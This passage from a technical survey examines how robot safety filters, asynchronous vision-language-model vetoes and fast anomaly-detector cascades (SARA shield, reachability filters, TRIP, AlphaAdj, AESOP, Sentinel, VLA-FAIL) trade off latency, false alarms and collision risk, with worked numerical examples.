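The people in the recordings worked beside a stationary arm, so they had no motion to react to. A test with a moving arm gave similar results, 93.7% for SARA shield and 55.9% for stopping at the last moment. SARA shield's checks took 0.41 ms on average. Thumm and colleagues also measured the force of 100 clamping contacts with a test device, and none exceeded the limit.

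This approach can handle the hand that replaces the box, because the space that a seated person's hand could reach extends to the box well before the hand arrives. The arm therefore slows down without identifying anything at the gripper. However, the shield needs the position of every body part, with known limits on error and delay. Motion-tracking equipment supplied these positions in the experiments. In a home, some other fast system would have to find the people, and the guarantee would not cover anyone it missed. The energy limits also assume that people don't make the contact more forceful by moving into the arm.

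A complete stop suits a tabletop arm, but other robots may need a fallback that involves motion, such as the recovery paths that the drone system AESOP keeps ready. For VLA policies, *CarryOn* (2026) describes a shield that predicts how the gripper and the object it carries will move during an action chunk. The robot executes only the actions before the first predicted step that would bring either one too close to an obstacle. If the chunk's very first step would do so, the arm retreats a short distance.

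### States from which it is too late

A backward reachable set starts from the danger and works back. It contains every state from which the robot could end up in a forbidden region despite its best efforts. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds this set by assigning each state a value. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) gives a step-by-step version, which in simplified notation is

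V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max_a min_w V(f(s, a, w))}

Here ℓ(s) is the safety margin in state s, such as the distance to the forbidden region, and f gives the next state after the robot's action a and a disturbance w, such as a slipping wheel. The value of a state, V(s), is the smaller of its present margin and the highest next-state value the robot can guarantee despite the disturbance. A computer applies this rule to all states repeatedly until the values settle. The final V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have, starting from s, if it acts as safely as possible and the disturbances are as bad as possible.

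A robot driving toward a wall at 2 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² needs 1 m to stop. At 1.2 m from the wall, its value is 0.2 m. At 0.5 m, the margin is still 0.5 m, but the value is −0.5 m because a crash is already unavoidable.

A safety filter can use the sign of V directly. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), the least-restrictive version leaves commands unchanged until the robot is about to leave the safe set, then substitutes the safest action. A CBF filter starts limiting the robot's approach to the boundary earlier.

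The drawback is the amount of computation. With 100 grid points for each quantity, a wheeled robot described by its position and heading has a million states. An arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, would have 10²⁸ states. SARA shield avoids this problem by checking only the path the arm is about to take.

### Updating the filter during a run

*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets people add forbidden regions while a wheeled robot is driving. The robot starts with values computed from a map of the walls. When someone says "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape", a vision-language detector finds the tape in the camera image, and depth measurements place it on the map. The software then recalculates the values, starting from the old ones because most of the map hasn't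 changed.

This update took 3 s in one simulated home and ran in the background while the robot kept driving at up to 1 m/s with the old values. The speed formula would limit a robot that brakes at 2 m/s² and has a blind time of 3 s to 0.63 m/s as it approaches a stationary hazard first seen 2 m ahead. When Santos and colleagues gave the instruction 12 s into the run, it was too late for the robot to stay out of the area, and the filter could only steer it out as quickly as possible.

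The size of the forbidden region also depended on the wording of the instruction. When the robot was told to avoid "floormat and weights", the region was 0.83 times the true area, so the robot could enter part of the area it was supposed to avoid. With "exercise station", the region was 4.04 times the true area. The software also only adds regions, so a spill would stay forbidden after someone mopped it up. In a test on a small real robot, the robot stayed out of the taped area and reached its goal in 26 s, compared with 18 s for a planner that drove straight through.

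When a filter learns of new hazards during a run, the robot may already be in a state from which it cannot avoid them, even if it has complied fully with the old map. For example, a robot moving at 1 m/s that needs 0.25 m to stop cannot avoid a strip of tape that first appears on its map 0.2 m ahead. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) concludes that the software must check for such states at each update or keep an extra margin. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) also allows for new detections that make a previously safe region unsafe.

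Newer methods are designed to avoid the wait for recalculation. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* makes the context, such as the layout of a track, an input to the value function, so the function need not be recalculated when the layout changes. The learned filter by Tabbara and colleagues similarly uses a sentence as context. Poor vision explains only part of this filter's errors. When the simulator supplied exact object positions, the arm still hit a named object in 46% of episodes of the block-placing task, the same share as with camera images. In a wiping task, exact positions reduced collisions from 72% to 48%.

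*ShieldVLA* (2026) uses learned reachability values to train the VLA policy itself. Training rewards only task progress in states classified as safe by these values, and rewards recovery near unsafe states. The resulting policy may need fewer corrections, but this training doesn't shorten the blind time between semantic updates.

### The cost of caution

Robots with conservative limits often stand still. In Thumm and Althoff's first experiment, the arm reached its goal in about 65% of episodes both with and without the safety shield. With the shield, another 25% of episodes ran out of time, mostly because the person was in the way, and in 10% the recorded person walked into the stationary arm. The shield therefore mainly replaced dangerous collisions with delays.

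Strict limits make some tasks impossible. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks that uses an earlier version of the shield, includes handing objects to a person, which the robot can't do if the shield stops the arm before any contact. The developers therefore added a mode that slows the arm to 5 mm/s before contact. At that speed, the last 5 cm of a handover take 10 s.

A filter can also intervene more than necessary. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) shows that the standard safe controller steers as far from obstacles as it can, regardless of the robot's goal. Santos and colleagues' filter overrode the planner 24% of the time in one simulated home and 62% in the other. Needless interventions may eventually make a robot less safe, because they tempt developers to weaken the protection, as Uber did with its braking delay.

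Even so, the limits may not be cautious enough. Thumm and Althoff assumed a top human speed of 2 m/s and SARA shield assumes 1.6 m/s, but people can exceed both. The robot drives at 1.46 m/s when the nearest person is 2 m away and its blind time is 0.1 s. If that person runs toward it at 3 m/s, the robot is still moving at about 0.7 m/s when they collide.

Reachable sets of positions also miss hazards that have no clear position. Fumes from overheated oil can fill a kitchen while the arm keeps a safe distance from everyone in it. Tabbara and colleagues point out that spills, toppling objects and unstable stacks don't reduce to a fixed distance either. Stopping is also the wrong response to some hazards. If an arm freezes while pressing a hot iron on a shirt, the shirt will burn.

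In principle, a VLM could define such failures for the filter. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven VLMs on 500 images of a robot arm. In half of the images, the arm had disturbed an object it was supposed to leave alone. The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of these failures and raised a false alarm in 4.8% of the other images. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 85.6% of the failures but raised a false alarm in 64.4% of the other images. Three of the models detected at most 1.2% of the failures.

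### Tighter predictions of human motion

Much of the caution comes from assuming that a person could set off in any direction at full speed. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a trained network that uses the last 2 s of a person's movements to predict where 13 joints will be over the next 0.4 s. Conformal prediction then uses the network's errors on separate recordings to draw a sphere around each predicted position, just large enough to contain the joint with a chosen probability.

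The median sphere had a volume of 0.09 m³, compared with 0.69 m³ if we assume a speed of 2 m/s in any direction. That reduces the radius from about 55 cm to 28 cm, so an arm could often work at half the distance.

With the smaller spheres, a joint was outside its sphere in 0.016% of cases, 32 times as often as with the cautious model. Few of these misses would lead to a collision, and the estimated upper bound was 0.95 dangerous failures per million hours. This is just under the limit of one per million hours for the safety level that collaborative robots commonly have to meet. But the estimate assumes that the person is in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. If the risk grows in proportion to that time, the bound for someone who is always in the robot's path would be about 25 per million hours.

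The evaluation also left out all movements faster than 2 m/s, and the system assumes that exactly one person is present throughout. The evaluation therefore doesn't show how the system would handle a child running in. Each prediction took 66 ms on a powerful desktop computer, and about two thirds of that time went to checking whether the input was too different from the training data to trust.

The prediction ends after 0.4 s, and the spheres grow at 2 m/s again. A 0.4 s prediction is long enough to help an arm that reacts at once and stops in 0.3 s, but a robot that waits 1.4 s for a VLM would still have to allow for at least another 2 m of movement.

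## Vetoes that arrive while the robot is moving

A robot arm that waited for the VLM's safety judgment before every movement would get very little done. Many designs therefore use an asynchronous veto, in which the VLM runs in parallel with the controller. The VLM can slow or stop the robot at any moment, but the controller never waits for it.

Whether a veto protects anyone depends on both the VLM's accuracy and the system's design. The designer has to decide what the robot does before a verdict arrives, how the robot should treat a late or unreadable answer, how long a stop lasts and what evidence ends it.

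### One late veto, two defaults

Suppose the arm is carrying a plate at 0.5 m/s when a distance sensor detects a new object, someone's forearm, in its path 0.6 m ahead. The VLM starts one judgment per second with a latency of 0.4 s, so its veto arrives 0.4 to 1.4 s after the forearm appears. The arm then needs 0.3 s to stop.

If the default is "go unless stopped", the arm keeps its speed until the veto arrives. To avoid hitting the forearm, it has to start braking within 1.05 s, which it does in 65% of cases. In the other 35% it hits the forearm, usually at full speed because the veto arrives after contact. With the effective mass of 4.26 kg from the SARA shield experiments, a full-speed impact has an energy of 0.53 joules, slightly above the limit of 0.49 joules for clamping a hand with a blunt tool.

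If the default is "slow until cleared", the arm drops to 0.1 m/s as soon as the sensor detects the object. Even if the veto takes the full 1.4 s, the arm has moved only about 0.2 m.

| | Go unless stopped | Slow until cleared |
|---|---|---|
| The object is a forearm | Contact in 35% of cases | No contact |
| The object is a box the arm can safely pass | No delay | About 0.7 s lost on average |
| The VLM has crashed | Contact at 0.5 m/s | Contact at 0.1 m/s after about 5 s, unless a time limit stops the arm |

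If 5 of every 100 new objects are forearms, "slow until cleared" adds a little over a minute of delay per 100 objects and prevents one or two collisions. A faster VLM improves both defaults. With a latency and update interval of 0.2 s, the veto always arrives in time at this distance, and slowing for a box adds only about a quarter of a second. But if the forearm appears 0.2 m ahead, the arm that keeps its speed still hits it three times out of four.

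Slowing down can be harmful. In Xu and colleagues' city simulations, most collisions happened while the robot was stopped, waiting for its VLM to respond, so a mobile robot should wait somewhere out of people's way.

### When no usable answer arrives

If the VLM sends a message only when it detects danger, the controller receives nothing whether the VLM has crashed or the table is empty. The VLM therefore has to report "clear" as well, and the controller has to treat a long gap between messages as a veto. In the example above, the limit on that gap has to exceed 1.4 s, or the arm would stop during normal operation.

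In *Tripwire*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) built TRIP, a system in which a large model, the agent, chooses the robot's next action and writes a short program that checks the scene while the action runs. The program can query a smaller VLM, Qwen3.5-9B. If the program detects a problem, TRIP stops the robot before querying the agent about what to do next. On a real arm, a check took 0.24 s on average and an agent's decision 4.3 s. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.38 m during the check and 6.9 m during the decision.

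TRIP also stops the robot if the program crashes, exceeds its time limit or returns malformed output, whereas Age-aware AEGIS counts an unreadable answer as zero hands. But TRIP's time limit allows each check up to 4 s, so a stalled VLM could leave a real arm moving unsupervised for that long.

An arm that checks four times a second and stops at every unreadable answer would stop needlessly about every 25 s if 1% of answers were unreadable. One program that the agent wrote for hanging a mug ignores a single unreadable answer from a camera and stops the arm after two in a row. If such failures were independent, this would reduce the needless stops to about one every 40 minutes, but the program would have to wait for another check before stopping the arm. A VLM that has failed once may well fail again, so needless stops would probably be more frequent in practice.

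The stop command can also fail. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a position paper from Grid Robotics, distinguishes between a cancellation the software has requested, one the robot has accepted and one that is complete. A successful reply to the request doesn't mean the arm has stopped, so the software has to confirm this from the joint readings before it sends a conflicting command. A timeout also doesn't mean that the action never ran. If a robot repeats "pour the water" because it received no confirmation, it may pour water into a glass that is already full.

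### What ends a stop

Restarting the arm should require more evidence than stopping it, because a mistaken stop wastes time while a mistaken restart can cause an injury. One "hand" verdict can be enough to stop the arm, but a single "no hand" verdict should not restart it.

In one of TRIP's runs on the real arm, a person reached toward the gripper, and the agent resumed the task only after no hand had been visible for 2 s, or eight images at about four images per second. If the VLM overlooks a visible hand in 10% of images at random, it will almost never miss the hand in eight images in a row. But a hand hidden behind the gripper is missing from all eight, however reliable the VLM is, so a second camera helps more than a longer wait. In another run, the person took away the towel that the arm was about to hang up, and the arm held still until the towel was back.

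A single distance threshold can make a robot stop and start repeatedly when somebody stands near it. Chen and colleagues therefore tested a fixed rule with two thresholds. The rule stops the robot when a person comes within 0.6 m and lets it move again once the person has stayed beyond 0.7 m for 1 s. They compared this rule with others in simulated kitchens, where a person mopped the floor, moved objects or worked beside the robot.

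| Rule | No contact with the person | Task completed without contact |
|---|---|---|
| Agent looks only between actions | 61.3% | 31.0% |
| Fixed stop within 0.6 m | 86.0% | 16.1% |
| Agent's first checking program, never changed | 61.3% | 33.3% |
| Agent can rewrite the program (TRIP) | 81.3% | 38.7% |

The fixed stop was safest but completed the fewest tasks, because the robot stays stopped for as long as a person is near it. The agent can do better by changing the rule after each stop. The template for its programs reduces the stopping distance from 0.6 m to 0.3 m once the person has stood still for 5 s. The robot can then work beside somebody chopping vegetables, although that person can still reach out at any moment.

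The simulation paused whenever a model was computing, so these figures exclude the veto's delay. They also count any contact as a failure, even if the person walked into a stationary robot. On the real arm, where nothing paused, TRIP completed 25 of 40 trials in which a person blocked the arm or moved its target. The version that looks only between actions completed 5, and the arm's VLA policy alone completed 1.

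A release can also be out of date, because the image it is based on may be several seconds old by the time the agent decides to resume. TRIP starts a checking program when motion resumes, so it can stop the arm again within a fraction of a second if a hand has returned.

### Actions that cannot be undone

A late veto on a motion through free space does little harm if it arrives before contact, because the arm can stop and move back. Other actions cannot be undone. A cut is permanent as soon as the blade touches the material. A cup released half a metre above the floor lands 0.32 s later, before a VLM with a latency of 0.4 s can return a verdict on the release. If a robot starts pouring water onto a laptop at 50 ml per second, 70 ml spills before a veto that takes 1.4 s arrives.

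These actions need a verdict before they begin. The arm can carry the cup to its destination under an asynchronous veto, then hold it there until the VLM approves the release. If the verdict is late, the robot only pauses, still holding the cup. The software can often avoid this pause by sending the request shortly before the arm arrives. A request sent 0.5 s ahead returns in time, but its verdict is based on an image that is 0.5 s old at the release. If a hand arrives every 20 s on average, there is about a 2.5% chance that one has appeared since the image was taken, so a fast sensor also has to watch the space below the cup.

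A veto that arrives after a slow action such as pouring has begun can still limit the damage, but only if the robot responds in the right way. If the robot froze with the jug tilted, the water would keep running, so it has to turn the jug upright.

Pu and colleagues conclude that a household monitor with a 6.25 s delay would probably intervene only after irreversible harm. When the vision-language model is unsure, *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends actions that are reversible or that gather information, such as looking from another angle.

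Checking actions before they start need not take much time. In *LEASH*, where a model scores actions beforehand, the checks lengthened an average run by 3.6% with GPT-6 Astra as the planner and by 0.2% with GPT-6.1 Sol, both within the statistical uncertainty. Run time includes the planner's own computing time, so the checks might lengthen runs by a larger percentage with a faster planner.

### AlphaAdj's graded veto

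A veto can also restrain a robot to varying degrees. AlphaAdj, Chen and Chandra's navigation system, lowers the CBF factor α, and with it the robot's permitted approach speed, as its VLM's caution score rises.

The VLM receives only the camera image, and the controller handles distance and speed. It first computes a cap on α from geometry:

α_cap = (0.2 + 0.4q²) / (1 + v/0.5)

Here v is the robot's forward speed in m/s, up to 0.5, and q is its clearance to the nearest obstacle divided by 1.5 m, but at most 1. The controller keeps the cap between 0.2 and 0.6. It then lowers α according to the score:

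α = 0.05 + (α_cap − 0.05)(1 − c)

where c is the caution score after a curve has spread out its middle range. The result can never exceed the cap or fall below 0.1. At full speed and 1.5 m from an obstacle, the cap is 0.30. The score for a cardboard box, 0.357, lowers α to 0.22, and the score for a person, 0.513, lowers it to 0.14.

AlphaAdj drops its stored score when the robot passes the obstacle or another obstacle becomes more pressing. It also discards any score older than 1.8 s and returns to the cap, which makes the robot less cautious. In the example, α rises from 0.14 to 0.30, so the robot may approach the person about twice as fast once the VLM stops returning scores. The cap still limits its speed, but the default is to proceed unless the VLM restrains the robot. A more protective version would keep applying the score for a person until a new score arrived.

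The software also counts the score's age from its arrival instead of from image capture, as age-aware AEGIS does. The average round trip is 0.158 s, so the error is small compared with the 1.8 s limit.

In their test with identical geometry, Chen and Chandra compared AlphaAdj with its cap used alone and with two earlier methods, OA-CBF and PACBF, that adjust a CBF without camera images.

| Controller | Clearance to object | Clearance to person |
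|---|---|---|
| OA-CBF | 0.688 m | 0.688 m |
| Geometric cap alone | 0.963 m | 0.963 m |
| PACBF | 1.052 m | 1.052 m |
| AlphaAdj | 1.141 m | 1.546 m |

The extra 0.405 m for a person is about the distance somebody walks in a quarter of a second. When no person was there, the path around the object was only 1.4% longer than with the cap alone, compared with 5.0% longer for a fixed low α that left similar room for a person.

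The extra room also prevented collisions when the person moved. With the cap alone, the robot hit people crossing its path at 0.7 to 0.9 m/s, while AlphaAdj avoided them up to 0.85 m/s, about half of normal walking speed. In a cluttered warehouse scene, a person stood still until the robot was near and then stepped into its way. AlphaAdj avoided contact in every trial, while the other three controllers hit the person every time. AlphaAdj had left more room before the person moved, so it didn't need a quick new verdict. These simulations covered selected conditions, so they don't give an overall collision rate. Chen and Chandra also demonstrated an encounter between a real wheeled robot and a person but published no clearance measurements.

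The VLM only weakly distinguishes people from objects. It gave a hospital bed a score of 0.553, higher than its score for a single person. On five matched pairs of images, the average gap between the person and object scores was 0.14, compared with 0.80 for the larger model GPT-5.6. But GPT-5.6 was too slow for the control system, so Chen and Chandra could test it only on recorded images.

### Gemini Robotics ER 2 and people nearby

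Google presents Gemini Robotics ER 2's ability to stop a humanoid when people are nearby as a safety feature. Hansen and Xu's announcement includes results from a Human Proximity benchmark, which tests how well a model detects people. The announcement doesn't include how close the person came to the humanoid or how long the robot took to stop, and it refers readers to a separate safety report for details.

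Parada describes another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the model refuses unsafe commands and asks for human help when uncertain. Making good decisions on this test does not show that the robot would stop in time.

Google's developer guide gives a limit of one video frame per second. If the VLM took 0.5 s to answer, the robot would take up to roughly 1.5 s to react, and a humanoid might need another second to stop without falling. A walking person covers about 4 m in those 2.5 s. The robot could stop in time for somebody approaching from across a large room, but not for somebody stepping out from behind a shelf.

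The guide's sample code also doesn't provide such a stop. Its periodic prompt is about task progress and doesn't mention people. The code runs each robot action as an ordinary function call, so if a developer adds a "walk" function that returns only on arrival, the program can't send new images or receive a stop command until the robot gets there.

According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, a new prompt interrupts ER 2's current reasoning and pending commands. If the periodic prompts do the same, a judgment that takes longer than a second might never finish.

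Parada calls stopping when someone comes too close "a key requirement in collaborative safety standards", but those standards require a protective stop with a known worst-case reaction time. In its model card, Google DeepMind tells users not to use ER 2 where "a malfunction could reasonably foreseeably lead to death, personal injury, or property damage". That includes a humanoid that depends on the model to avoid hitting people. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the stop in the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A developer could still use ER 2 to pause the robot early and resume its work later, as long as a certified sensor can stop the robot without the model.

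## Fast detectors that call for a slow review

A VLM that judges one image after another spends most of its time on scenes in which nothing is wrong. In a cascade, a fast, lightweight detector checks every frame, and the system calls the slow VLM only when a frame looks unusual. The robot can slow down as soon as the detector raises an alarm, so its first reaction doesn't have to wait for the VLM.

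### Comparing each scene with ordinary ones

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) introduced this design in AESOP, a system for drones and other fast robots. AESOP was built to handle dangers that a robot's usual sensors don't detect. For example, a delivery drone may locate its landing pad exactly and be able to land there while the building underneath is on fire.

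Before deployment, AESOP collects observations from safe, ordinary operation. An object detector describes each image in words, and a language model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. In flight, AESOP does the same with each new image and computes an anomaly score:

s = −max cos(e_i, e_t)

Here e_t is the new embedding, the e_i are the stored ones, and cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 for a perfect match. The simplest score therefore depends only on the most similar stored scene, but most of the experiments used the five most similar.

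AESOP sets its alarm threshold by scoring each stored scene against all the others and picking the value that 95% of them stay below, so about 5% of ordinary frames trigger an alarm. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) applies the same rule to camera images from ships, which led to an alarm whenever the best match fell below 0.7625. In a small test with artificially edited images, the detector caught every anomaly and flagged about 4% of ordinary images.

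After an alarm, AESOP gives a large language model (LLM) the description of the scene, the drone's task and a list of fallbacks. The LLM either lets the drone continue or chooses a fallback. In one real flight, an unfamiliar keyboard on the floor set off the detector, and the LLM correctly let the drone land. When another drone occupied the landing spot, the LLM chose a second spot, and when both spots were occupied, it chose a holding zone.

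### Keeping the fallbacks within reach

The LLM's choice is useless if the drone can no longer reach the place by the time the answer arrives. At every time step, AESOP therefore plans one path toward the goal and one to each available fallback region, such as an open field. Each fallback path must arrive within T steps. The plans also have to meet two conditions:

- All the paths begin with the same command.
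- The fallback paths share their first K commands, where K is the greatest number of steps the LLM may need.

Before an alarm, the drone executes the first command and plans again, so it keeps moving toward its goal. After an alarm, it keeps the same set of fallbacks and shortens the shared part of its planned paths by one command at each step. The paths separate only when the time allowed for the LLM's answer runs out, so every fallback is still reachable when the answer arrives. The drone usually descends and slows down while it waits.

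Sinha and colleagues prove a theorem about this method. If the planner can find a path to at least one fallback region at the start, then:

1. The drone always stays within the set limits on its state and commands.
2. At least one fallback region is always within reach.
3. If the LLM chooses a region after an alarm, the drone is in that region from T + 1 steps after the alarm onward.

The proof assumes that the drone can remain in each region indefinitely, as it can once it has landed. A path that reaches a region now can then be extended at the next step by dropping the command just executed and adding one that keeps the drone in the region. Repeating this argument covers the whole flight.

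The theorem guarantees only one region because two paths that share K commands share only K − 1 once the drone executes the first. The planner may therefore have to give up a region before an alarm to keep K shared commands. The remaining region could be the wrong one for the hazard, although several regions stayed reachable in the experiments.

The theorem also assumes that the drone moves exactly as predicted, with no gusts of wind, and that the LLM answers within K steps. Sinha and colleagues leave late answers to future work. The theorem does not guarantee that the detector flags the hazard or that the LLM chooses well.

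### 500 simulated flights

Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment. Each planning step lasted 0.1 s. K was 15 steps and T was 40, so the drone had 1.5 s to wait for the LLM and another 2.5 s to reach the region.

AESOP reached the region the LLM chose in 100% of flights. A planner that also kept fallback paths ready, but continued toward the goal until the LLM answered, reached it in 23%. A planner that looked for a path only after the LLM answered succeeded in 15%. Keeping fallback paths ready therefore helped little unless the drone also kept them reachable while it waited.

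The 100% follows from the design and doesn't measure how often the LLM chose the right region. The simulation also supplied the observations as text and assumed that the LLM always answered within 1.5 s. The measured times on the real drone's computer, a Jetson AGX Orin, were less favourable:

| Component | Mean time in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Path planner | 23 ms |
| Object detector | 25 ms |
| MPNet, a small embedding model | 28 ms |
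| Mistral, a large embedding model | 320 ms |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with reasoning, in the cloud | 3.10 s |
| GPT-4 with reasoning, in the cloud | 18.88 s |

If the reviewer takes 3.10 s, a robot following a 4 s plan has 0.9 s left to reach safety. GPT-4 would have taken longer than the entire plan. A small VLM like the one in age-aware AEGIS now responds in under half a second, but reviewers that reason at length, like the agent in TRIP, still take several seconds.

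### Missed hazards and false alarms

Suppose the detector flags 95% of hazards and the reviewer recognizes 90% of those. The cascade then catches

0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

Of the remaining 14.5%, the reviewer wrongly dismisses 9.5 points and never receives the other 5, so even a perfect reviewer could raise the total only to 95%.

These rates are close to the best that Sinha and colleagues measured. Their detector caught 95% of anomalies in simulated driving scenes, and GPT-4 recognized 89% of the dangerous anomalies in a separate set of aircraft scenarios. But the detector reached 95% using Mistral, which can check only about three scenes a second on the drone's computer. The version with MPNet could run almost 20 times a second, but it caught only 69%. If the reviewer recognized 90% of the anomalies that this version caught, the total would fall to 62%.

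Both versions also received perfect descriptions of the driving scenes. When the descriptions came from an object detector, which often misread the simulated images, the accuracy of the Mistral version fell from 94% to 70%.

False alarms are the other difficulty. If the detector checks 20 frames per second and flags 5% of ordinary ones, it raises about one false alarm a second. A reviewer that takes 3 s per alarm would receive three new ones during each review and never catch up. AESOP avoids the backlog by ignoring further alarms until the current review ends, but the next false alarm would then start another review about a second later.

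The consequences of false alarms depend on whether they are scattered or come in runs. The table assumes a 3 s review and no new alarms during it.

| False alarms | Average wait after a review | Time under review |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 1 s | 75% |
| Scattered, two flagged frames in a row required | 21 s | 12.5% |
| Scattered, three in a row required | 7 min | 0.7% |
| In runs of 2 s | 37 s | 7.5% |

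Requiring three flagged frames in a row removes scattered false flags and delays a true alarm by only 0.1 s. It doesn't remove runs of false flags, which occur when the detector flags a harmless object, such as an unfamiliar keyboard, in every frame. For such cases, Sinha and colleagues suggest having the detector learn from the reviewer's answers, so that the same harmless object doesn't trigger a second review.

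The 5% rate also holds only when the surroundings resemble the stored scenes. When the stored data left out the driving routes on which anomalies occurred, the false alarm rate rose to 19% with Mistral and to 57% with a detector that compared images directly. A household robot would probably have the same problem in a new kitchen.

### Running the slow model without an alarm

Sentinel, a monitor for robot arms, counts false alarms per episode instead of per frame. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces it for policies that produce action chunks. Such a policy often executes only the first part of a chunk before computing the next, so successive chunks overlap in time. Sentinel samples many possible chunks each time and measures how much the old and new ones differ where they overlap. It adds up these differences over the episode and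 raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a level that only about 5% of successful episodes reach.

This check detects erratic behaviour, such as an arm switching back and forth between two ways around an obstacle, but misses an arm that steadily puts an object in the wrong place. Sentinel therefore has a VLM review the video of the episode in parallel, without waiting for an alarm. GPT-4o took 14.0 s on average, which Agia and colleagues consider acceptable because failures of this second kind don't need an immediate response.

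In simulated tests dominated by steady failures, the fast check alone caught 44% of failures, while combining it with GPT-4o caught 93%, with a 7% increase in false alarms. When failures were erratic, in a box-closing task, the fast check caught 99% and GPT-4o caught 77%. In 20 trials of a real robot pushing a chair, ten of which were failures, the fast check caught eight failures and GPT-4o caught nine. The combination caught all ten, with one false alarm.

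HD-Guard, the household monitor with a small and a large VLM, is closer to AESOP because it runs the large VLM only when the small one's judgment is uncertain. Its average latency is 3.10 s, about half the 6.25 s that Pu and colleagues measured for a large VLM alone. But the small VLM alone takes 3.07 s, so HD-Guard has no fast detector in the sense used here.

Adding the large VLM raised the safety score from 18.0 to 24.9 out of 100. Regrouping the published results by when the first warning came shows where the gain came from:

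| First warning | Small VLM alone | HD-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | 45% | 25% |
| In time | 13% | 15% |
| Too late | 17% | 46% |
| None | 26% | 13% |

The large VLM removed many premature warnings and caught some hazards that the small one missed, but this mostly added late warnings, some of which earn partial credit. The share of timely warnings hardly rose. InternVL3.5-8B, a single model, scored 28.4.

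Pu and colleagues argue that HD-Guard compensates for its latency by warning early, by 2.39 s on average. But a good average doesn't help when a particular warning comes late, and a warning given before any sign of danger is a false alarm even if an accident follows. The large VLM also receives only the last two frames, and in one example HD-Guard missed a hazard because the decisive clue was visible only earlier.

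### Detectors inside the policy

Newer detectors use numbers that the VLA policy computes anyway. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combine two checks and raise an alarm if either exceeds its threshold. The first measures how unusual the policy's internal features are, just before it turns them into actions:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the current list of features, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ describes how they normally vary together. A deviation counts for more if the training data varied little in that direction. The second check compares overlapping action chunks, as Sentinel does, but uses only the chunks the policy has already produced. Drawing many samples, as Sentinel does, took too long for real-time use with the large policies that Seligmann and colleagues tested.

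VLA-FAIL adds 1 to 3 ms to a computation of 77 to 136 ms. In tests with two policies on six real tasks, it caught 33% to 100% of failures, depending on the task and policy. The wide range may be partly due to the small number of runs used to set the thresholds, since one odd run among 20 can make a detector much less sensitive. The check on action chunks averages over time to avoid false alarms, which delays its response.

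*Progress Probes P^2* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted sum of π0.5's internal activations to estimate the fraction of the task that remains. The monitor, Progress Probes, compares this estimate with the fraction expected from the time elapsed. If successful runs last 20 s on average, half the task should remain after 10 s. If the estimate at that point is 0.8, the arm is behind by 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when this lag exceeds a threshold.

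The estimate takes 0.026 ms, compared with 550 ms for Robometer, a monitor based on a 4-billion-parameter VLM. The table shows results from simulation, with each threshold set to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs.

| Monitor | Failures caught halfway through the run | Caught by the end | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | 19% | 64% | 60% of the run |
| Robometer | 8% | 33% | 67% of the run |
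| Robometer, further trained on these tasks | 34% | 72% | 56% of the run |

Progress Probes computes its estimate about 20,000 times as fast as Robometer, but on average its alarm still comes 12 s into a 20 s run. Signs of failure take time to appear and build up, so saving half a second of computation makes little difference here. The further-trained Robometer raises its alarms slightly earlier despite being much slower.

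Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how well each monitor separated failing moments from successful ones on a real robot arm, using a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Progress Probes averaged 0.78 over six tasks, and Sentinel's fast check averaged 0.45. But Progress Probes scored only 0.26 when the arm had to pour coffee beans without spilling them. Spilled beans take up a small part of the image, so the policy's activations may hardly change. A version trained on other tasks scored 0.84 on the same task, so results from 20 runs per task are probably unstable.

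Other lightweight detectors have similar advantages over a VLM for this job. *ReAP* (2026) describes one that beat Robometer in two simulated settings with much lower latency. Li and colleagues cite RC-NF, which learns how the robot and the relevant objects move in successful demonstrations and signals a deviation in under 100 ms.

### Whether these detectors still need a reviewer

If stopping is a safe response to every alarm, the robot can stop without a reviewer. For example, an arm that jerks back and forth should stop whatever the cause. The robot needs a reviewer when the right response depends on what is wrong, or when it has to decide whether to resume. The reviewer can be a person instead of a model. Seligmann and colleagues suggest letting a human operator take over after an alarm, and the ship system holds a safe course until a person takes control.

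But detectors that predict whether a policy will fail at its task don't address dangers that arise when the task succeeds. An arm may put a sealed container in a microwave smoothly and on schedule, while the policy's internal features remain familiar. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss failures that are consistent in both features and actions, such as ignoring an instruction. They suggest adding a VLM and warn against relying on VLA-FAIL's predictions alone for safety around people.

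*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) tested three general-purpose VLMs in three robot applications and found that they could warn before unsafe events. The evaluation was offline, so it doesn't show that the warnings would reach a moving robot in time.

### Hazards that look ordinary

The most serious weakness of a cascade is that its detector checks for unusual inputs, so a hazard that looks ordinary never reaches the reviewer. In the aircraft scenarios, Sinha and colleagues found that a detector could confuse a dangerous flock of birds with the single birds in its stored data. A better reviewer wouldn't help in such a case, because the detector wouldn't trigger a review.

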